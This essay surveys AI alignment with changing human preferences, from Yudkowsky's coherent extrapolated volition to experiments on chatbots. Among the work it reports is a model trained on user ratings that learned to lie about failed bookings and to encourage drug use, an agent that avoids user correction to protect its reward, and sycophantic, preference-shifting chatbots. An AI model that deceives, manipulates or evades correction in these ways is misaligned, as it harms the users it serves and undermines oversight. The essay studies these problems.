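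An agent that judges plans by its current reward function gains nothing directly from changing that function to give more reward. But if it takes into account that a correction from the user would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If it plans as though its later behaviour won't change, it neither avoids the user nor tampers with the rewards, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

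These results depend on assumptions that a person's wants don't meet. Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function has no direct effect on the world, and that the score depends only on the world, not on what the reward function later becomes. But a programmer who comes to want Y will behave differently, and he may care now about what sort of person he turns into. Scoring by his present wants removes the AI's motive to give him easier ones, but not every motive to change him. If he keeps interrupting the AI's work on X, the AI could still gain by making him lose interest in interrupting.

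Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a system that can change a person's preferences. The system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores 100 by his new ones. If the system scores each step by what Bob wants at that step, and plans over more than two steps, its best plan is to show him the theories. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time follow roughly this scoring rule, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

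Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences protects him from conspiracy theories if he dislikes them at the start. But if he starts out as a believer, the system keeps him one and draws him back if he stops believing. The rule can also lead a system to change the preferences it serves. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as one would make him hate it. A system that scores by his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even after he comes to hate it.

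Present wants can also be mistaken. If the programmer wants X only because he wrongly believes it will cure his illness, an AI that serves the wants he had on the first day will keep supplying X after he learns the truth. Yudkowsky's remedy is extrapolation, which means working out what the programmer would want if he knew more.

A designer who wants to allow some changes to preferences has to say which ones are legitimate. In the comments under *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky accepted changes that come from learning a fact but rejected those that come from a drug. A commenter doubted that he would accept even changes that come from facts if an AI had chosen which facts to tell him. Yudkowsky replied that there were some AIs he would trust to give him drugs and others he wouldn't trust to tell him true facts. So how a preference was changed can't settle whether the change is legitimate.

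It is also unclear which moment's preferences the AI should satisfy. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order her some. The assistant can respect her earlier decision or her present one, but not both. Always serving the earliest preferences would not work in general. One reader asked whether someone born in 1800 should have refused to listen to modern arguments against slavery. An AI that served only what that person wanted in 1800 would have no reason to let him hear them.

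Carroll and colleagues compared eight scoring rules and found that each one either risked rewarding influence that people would not want or was too cautious to be practical. The most careful rule permits a plan only if it rates at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. They note that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. Suppose Bob dislikes exercise at first and comes to love it. Most people would be glad that the system had persisted, so the numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether a change is for the better.

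### What experiments show

Yudkowsky's imaginary AI can rewrite a person's desires. A chatbot can only converse, but it can please a user with an answer he likes, influence what he believes, does or wants for a time, or change what he values. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences more finely, into short-term wants, goals that serve as means, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values, which tend to persist.

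Training a model on users' approval can teach it to deceive and manipulate them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded, and to encourage drug use and violence in users who rated encouragement highly. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, it learned to recognise them from background details and behaved normally with the rest.

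In another of their set-ups, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as taking up smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead. This result is the closest to Yudkowsky's example, because influencing users raised their later ratings. But the researchers had arranged for users who went ahead to have a good experience, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

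Real people also favour chatbots that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people clearly prefer AI that validates them unconditionally, even though this can worsen their judgement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots: one that affirmed their views, a neutral one and one that challenged them. When asked which they would like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one.

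In the same project, 1,364 people spent three weeks either discussing personal matters with one of these chatbots or, in a control group, using none. People generally preferred to take their problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the affirming chatbot than among users of the neutral one. The affirming chatbot's users were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people. These effects are small, but they concern what people want and enjoy outside the conversation.

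Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, distinguished wanting a chatbot from liking it. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a language model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet the relationship-seeking versions left people's intention to seek AI companionship in future about 6 points higher, with no discernible benefit to their emotional or social health. Across the trial, 23% of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less.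 A developer who measured success by demand rather than enjoyment would count those people as successes.

In both trials the researchers made the chatbots affirming or warm on purpose, so the results don't show that ordinary training would do the same. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined ordinary use through an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common kind of severe case, which concerned beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

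Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that stands in for human raters during training. They used it to choose among Claude's responses to 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Choosing the responses it scored highest did not much change how often harmful answers appeared. The raw ratings therefore favoured the risky conversations more than this preference model did.

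Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, but the researchers found no evidence that anyone's value judgements had become distorted. This is weak reassurance, because their method could detect such a change only if the user recognised it within the same conversation. The trials give better evidence that chatbots can shift people's wants than that they can change their values. None of these studies shows a system giving a person a new want because that want is easier to satisfy, which is what Yudkowsky expects from a far more capable AI.

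### Machines that stay uncertain

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks human preferences are the right target for AI, but he shares the worry about changing them. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he proposes that a machine should aim to satisfy people's preferences while staying uncertain about what they are, and should treat what people say and do as evidence. If the programmer starts asking for Y because the machine has tampered with him, the machine has only spoiled its evidence about what he prefers. Like Yudkowsky's first calculator, it is trying to answer a question whose answer doesn't depend on what it does.

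Everitt and colleagues analyse a design of this type. Under assumptions like their earlier ones, the system's only incentive to influence the information people give it is to make that information more accurate. In the grid example, if the system knows that the user's correction is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds.

The designers still have to tell the system how people's behaviour reflects their preferences. It can't learn this from data, because it never observes the preferences themselves. If the designers get this wrong, the system may dismiss a sincere correction as uninformative. The common assumption that people choose more or less rationally in line with their preferences may not hold for someone the system has manipulated. The system might also seek information in unwelcome ways, such as by interrogating people.

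The design also assumes that there is one fixed set of preferences to discover. Russell knows about this problem, since he co-wrote the paper about Bob and Alice. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think it is a reason to give up preferences as the target. They accept that an AI could aim at what a person would prefer with more information, which deals with changes that come from learning. But someone's preferences may also change because they take up a new way of life or adapt to oppressive conditions, and the new preferences needn't be better informed than the old ones.

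Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences come from deeper values and reasons, and that a general-purpose assistant should meet a standard of good assistance that society agrees on. Such an assistant would stay uncertain about what a person wants, as Russell proposes. It would leave hard choices to the person and let his values develop without manipulation, and it might refuse to help him harm others. By this standard, making the programmer want iron atoms is bad assistance even if he is delighted afterwards.

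To apply the standard, however, someone has to say what counts as manipulation, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes in values from illegitimate ones. Kanwal and Tran propose that designers regulate how AI changes people's preferences, partly by requiring that people endorse the changes on reflection. But a sufficiently persuasive AI might also be able to get people to endorse the changes.

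Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people generally help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count over time. A developer could train an assistant on human judgements of good help. Yudkowsky's objection about loopholes would still apply if the assistant's score depended on those judgements and it were powerful enough to search for cases that people misjudge.

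## From present wants to extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed extrapolation, his remedy for mistaken wants, as a goal for AI in May 2004, before he wrote Subhan and Obert's dialogue. His 2008 posts added a philosophical account to go with it. Both the proposal and the account go back to a mistake he made as a teenager.

### From an unknown morality to human wishes

In *Could Anything Be Right?*, a post from July 2008, Yudkowsky describes what he believed in 1999. He thought he knew nothing about morality. For all he knew, it required human extinction, and in that case he saw no virtue in resisting. But he expected a superintelligence to reason its way to the right answer, even if it was built without any particular values. This was an extreme form of Obert's view, since it made morality so independent of human beings that they might know nothing about it.

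Yudkowsky had failed to ask where the machine would get a method for discovering morality. A programmer who doesn't know what would count as an answer has no reason to expect any particular program to find it. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which someone who thinks that beavers are pure white, live in deserts and weigh 300 pounds has no beliefs about beavers at all, true or false. In the same way, a person must be right about some of morality before he can be wrong about the rest. Yudkowsky concluded that the starting point has to be whatever a human brain would recognise as right. One reader objected that intuitions we find in our DNA are as arbitrary as a commandment we find on a tablet. They may be, but Yudkowsky's argument was about what gives the word "right" its meaning, and a commandment that nobody would recognise as moral can't give it any.

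In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) says that he made the mistake at sixteen and took until twenty to admit there was a problem. He then began to ask what would happen if an AI's programmers got its goals wrong on the first try. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI would need. He later admitted that in those years he had focused on questions of structure to avoid the question of what the AI should aim at. The 2004 paper gives his answer, part of which he revised within two days, leaving both versions in the text.

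### Fred and the two boxes

Fred has to choose between two closed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. He wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his "decision" and the sense in which he wants box B his "volition".

Yudkowsky offers several descriptions of what goes wrong if a helper who knows the diamond is in box B gives Fred box A. Fred will be disappointed, and he will wish he had chosen the other box. He wanted "the box containing the diamond", and named box A only because of his guess. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B. These descriptions all favor box B here, but they don't always agree. If an AI made Fred love empty boxes, he would feel no disappointment or regret, but it would still be true that he had wanted the diamond.

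A friend who knows Fred's volition still has to decide how to help him. The friend could advise him, open both boxes, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him make his mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

To answer other questions, Fred would have to change much more. Suppose he is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and we ask what program a good AI should run. He would need years of education to answer, and the different people he could become would write different programs. But some of his present wishes already apply. For example, he wouldn't want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he may not know what a paperclip is.

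To get from Fred's mind to his volition, an AI needs a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a "dynamic". Anyone can give that name to a bad procedure. Yudkowsky imagines one that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. He suggests three rough measures of how far to trust the result:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. If Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and nobody can say more than that, his volition about bananas is spread out.
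- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Fred is muddled if he won't want the banana when he gets it but will complain indignantly when he doesn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to Fred as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree. At a medium distance he would need long education and argument, after which it would seem obvious. At a long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

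### Knowing more and becoming better

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to all of humanity, under four conditions. The first, that we "knew more", covers Fred's mistake about the boxes. The second, that we "thought faster", covers cases in which someone has the facts but hasn't worked out what follows from them. For example, a person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week's thought, and prefer it. Yudkowsky also includes thinking more cleverly in this condition.

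The third condition is that we "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, and says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. If we could look inside Fred's mind, we would find that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. We would also find that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Such beings are a myth, but Fred would still wish to be free of hatred after learning this, and his wish would grow stronger over the years. If he hated less, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, though he notes that this takes a medium-distance extrapolation.

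Fred's want to kill may be his strongest at that moment, but his individual volition excludes it because it conflicts with another of his wants, about what kind of person to be. The procedure has no separate rule against murder. If Fred approved of his hatred, and would still approve of it however much he learned and thought, his individual volition might include the killing.

The example also depends on which part of Fred revises the rest. Someone could instead extrapolate a Fred with weaker scruples, who would look back on his old hesitation with contempt. Yudkowsky chooses the Fred with less hatred because that is the change Fred hopes for. But Arbital's account of extrapolation includes greater self-control, with the caveat that this raises further questions about which parts of a person should control which others.

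Yudkowsky doesn't want people to treat their friends this way, because he thinks human beings are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of interfering with other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human helper should accept that. Yudkowsky sees more danger in a powerful machine that takes requests literally. A genie that warned Fred about a fatal wish but granted it because he told it to stop arguing would hardly be helping him.

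The fourth condition is that we "had grown up farther together". People form their values around other people, so a Fred who developed alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide to what Fred would become. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include the social influences that make people kinder. He admits that nobody can predict social life in detail and relies on the measure of spread to show where prediction fails.

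### Where volitions agree

Billions of extrapolated people would still disagree about many things. The AI is supposed to act only where their wishes cohere, and Yudkowsky meant this to depend on how strong and clear the wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* applies this to animals. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small minority who strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it.

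The 2004 rules also make it easier to stop something than to start it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant, far more intelligent successors would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this would not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify protecting existing cheesecakes from destruction. If humanity's volition turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

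He soon came to see these rules as guesses about a pleasant society, and thought the first version of the AI didn't need to contain them. CEV was meant to be an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure that could find out what humanity wanted and then replace itself with that. The replacement might not be an AI that extrapolates volition. If people would not want their extrapolated volitions to run the world, the system should hand over to something else or shut down.

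Yudkowsky proposed a shared procedure rather than an AI for each person that served their own volition, because a shared procedure could still divide itself into individual ones later. Individual procedures would have no way to revise the rules that divided them, so the programmers' first guess about who counts as an individual would be permanent. He worried about infants in particular. A baby's mind may contain no wish to grow into a human adult, so an AI that served only the baby's volition might turn the baby into something else.

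Yudkowsky chose to extrapolate the volition of all humanity partly to give people less reason to fight over the AI. He imagines programmers from al-Qaeda who sincerely fear making a moral mistake, and asks what advice he would give them. He couldn't persuade them to adopt his values, and they couldn't persuade him to implement the Qur'an, but each side could advise the other to extrapolate beyond its present opinions and to include everyone. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would accept an AI with the other's figure built in, but both might accept one that reasons well from evidence.

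The comparison is only partly apt, because the scientists expect one true mass, while Arbital says that Alice and Bob may expect their volitions to differ even after extrapolation. Alice and Bob may still accept the procedure because neither can give other people a good reason to prefer one person's volition to everyone's. That makes CEV a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't show that the result would be right.

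### What each speaker contributes

Late in the dialogue, Subhan says one could regard Obert as computing an ever closer approximation to his "ideal wants". Obert would have higher-level values that define both what he values now and how he revises his values. Subhan calls this psychologically unrealistic, but it is close to what an AI would work out under CEV. A commenter guessed that the discussion was leading to Yudkowsky's "concept of volition".

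Under CEV, the AI looks only at human minds, including the arguments that move them, and not at any external source of morality. This fits Subhan's view, but CEV also includes Obert's point that present wants don't settle the matter. Yudkowsky hoped that extrapolation would reveal which of today's ordinary practices people will one day regard as they now regard slavery. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. This would answer Subhan's point about the random walk, since people would no longer measure progress by how close the past came to their present values, but only if the extrapolation had a consistent direction.

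In 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that all he could do was take the reply he would give under the four conditions "and call it the right answer", which sounds as though extrapolation makes the answer right. He later explained "right" as the name of a fixed standard. In *Mirrors and Paintings*, published after that explanation on 23 August 2008, he clarified that an AI should look at human brains because they contain the standard, and because people aren't clever enough to write it out by hand.

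A reader asked about the Pebblesorters, an imaginary species from an earlier post that cares only about sorting pebbles into heaps whose sizes are prime numbers. Yudkowsky replied that an AI running the same procedure on them would fill the universe with such heaps. He thought this would be wrong but not a malfunction, because the procedure only determines what a species' own standard implies.

### Why correct wants at all?

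If things are valuable only because people want them, it is unclear why what a person would want with better information should count for more than what they want now. The philosopher David Enoch raised this objection to theories of this kind in *Why Idealize?* (2005). We usually prefer a judgement made in good conditions because it is more likely to match a fact that doesn't depend on the judgement. For example, we trust a witness who saw an accident in daylight over one who saw it in fog. Someone who thinks that wants create value can't give this reason, and without it, preferring the better-informed want looks arbitrary.

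Yudkowsky has a good answer for Fred's boxes. Fred wanted the diamond, so the correction serves a want he already had. The same answer works for the case of Steve, because Fred wished to be free of hatred. CEV generalizes this in a further clause, under which a volition should take into account only those desires that the person would want it to take into account.

The answer is weaker for a person who doesn't want the correction. Yudkowsky considers a Fred who refuses even to discuss whether the diamond might be in box B. He calls this Fred muddled, because Fred would still be indignant to find box A empty. But suppose Fred really prefers to live by his own guesses and would accept an empty box without complaint. Then his present wants provide no reason to give him box B, and a designer who does so is relying on their own view of how people should choose.

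On the 2008 account, another reason to extrapolate is that what you would want after long thought is evidence about what is right. Arbital compares rightness to the number of grains of sand on a beach. If a superintelligence told you how many grains your brain would count, given unlimited time and knowledge, you would learn how many there are. Similarly, if a trustworthy AI told you that after long thought you would not want to eat cows, you would learn something about whether it is right to eat them. A pill can't change what this evidence is about, just as it can't change the accident a witness describes. But the number of grains doesn't depend on what anyone would conclude, whereas Yudkowsky's theory defines the moral standard partly by how the person would respond to further arguments. Enoch's objection can therefore be raised again, by asking why those responses belong in the definition.

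Muehlhauser and Helm recommended theories of this family, which they call ideal preference theories, as a promising basis for machine ethics. An AI that served uncorrected wants would hand Fred the empty box, which is a practical reason to accept the recommendation even without a full answer to Enoch. But that reason doesn't settle what makes the corrected wants authoritative.

### One answer or several

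The philosophers David Sobel (*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, 1994) and Connie Rosati (*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, 1995) doubted that the idea of a fully informed person is coherent. To compare two ways of life fairly, the person would have to know what each is like from the inside. But some experiences are possible only for people who have not had certain others, and living one life changes how a person would experience the next. If Fred had been a monk and then a soldier, he might judge both lives differently than if he had been a soldier first.

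Yudkowsky expected some of this, so he proposed comparing different orders of argument. In a remark quoted in a later explanation also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he says that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the coherent parts of a person's extrapolated volition, and was never a claim that the volition will be coherent. If there are several possible endpoints, the AI should keep acceptable options open and leave the choice to people.

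In Arbital's pizza example, people agree that they don't want a machine to kill them but disagree about toppings, so the AI should prevent the killing and leave the toppings alone. Even one person can be inconsistent, preferring onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions. A helpful AI could offer all three at once and see which the person takes, or just make sure that none of the pizza is poisonous. These examples show that an AI can be useful without complete agreement, but not how much people would agree on harder questions, such as whether to create new kinds of minds.

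According to Arbital, an extrapolation that found no agreement even about avoiding extinction would show that the designers had chosen a silly method. That is reasonable, but it means that the designers judge the method partly by whether they like its results. Arbital acknowledges this danger and warns against trying a dozen definitions until one passes, because that one would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

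Agreement doesn't guarantee a good result either. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* objects that an extrapolated morality is judged only by its own standards. The process starts from people's original values, but the definition of a successful result doesn't include them. A nasty morality could therefore count as a success if it were perfectly coherent and the people who held it had no wish to change it further.

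Yudkowsky considered a safeguard he called a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he also imagined Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Even many who wanted to abolish slavery would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Vetoing everything shocking might therefore block moral progress, but a judge who tolerated all of it would be no safeguard. Yudkowsky left open whether such a judge would be needed.

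### Reading the volition once or repeatedly

In a comment on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Tom McCabe imagined an outside power reprogramming everyone to enjoy murder, both as killers and as victims. He asked whether the AI should then change people back, stop them by force, or adopt their new values and create more people for them to kill. Another commenter replied that the answer depends on whether the AI reads humanity's volition once, when it first starts up, or keeps reading it as people change. They couldn't tell from the 2004 paper which Yudkowsky intended.

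The paper suggests updating the extrapolation as people change. Yudkowsky writes that humanity's volition may change as people grow up and make decisions, and that the AI should wait for decisions it can't predict. He also expected people's actual choices to count for more as they became wiser, until a direct vote could determine their volition. None of this addresses McCabe's reprogramming. If the AI started again from whatever minds it found, it would adopt the taste for murder. It might also regain the motive to give people wants that are easier to satisfy.

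The later theory is clearer. Arbital ties the standard to a person's mind at a particular moment, and describes CEV as what "currently existing humans" would want. It rejects asking an AI what civilisation will think in a thousand years, because the AI would influence the answer, and because people left to themselves might by then have accidentally altered their brains to feel only bliss. So the starting point should be people as they are before the AI acts, and later changes should count if those people would endorse them. On this reading, the AI would not adopt the values of the reprogrammed population. But someone born later would live under a standard drawn from other people's minds, unless those people would want that person's volition included.

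### Yudkowsky's later position

Yudkowsky kept CEV as the ideal but stopped recommending it as a first project. Arbital describes CEV as the best thing to do with an independent superintelligence if its builders can reliably give it a very complicated goal. It recommends that the first AI be a "Task AGI", which carries out limited jobs instead of shaping the whole future. CEV is meant to let people agree in advance on what to attempt afterwards.

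One reason is that even "know more" and "extrapolate a human" are complicated, value-laden instructions. Builders would probably have to create a system that can learn goals, use it to teach the AI to do what people mean, and only then tell the AI to carry out CEV. According to Arbital, anyone is unlikely to get all this right the first time they build a machine more intelligent than themselves.

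In a note added to LessWrong's copy of the entry in 2023, Yudkowsky shows how easily a small technical choice could ruin the result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested settling moral disagreements by negotiation, with a dictator chosen at random if the negotiation fails. Thomas Cederborg considered what would happen if 1% of people truly wanted to create a hell for everyone else. If the majority values its ideal future at 1, nothing at all at 0, and the hell at −100, then the random choice is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the majority. They would do better to give the 1% all the resources in return for a promise to do no harm.

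Yudkowsky agreed that this was a decisive reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't fit to implement CEV. He thought unenhanced humans probably shouldn't try it, even with a long time to deliberate.

He takes a similar position in his other recent writing. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that CEV was too complicated to teach an AI on the first try, and that the alternative, building an AI that accepts correction, had serious difficulties of its own. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and called for an international halt to its development.
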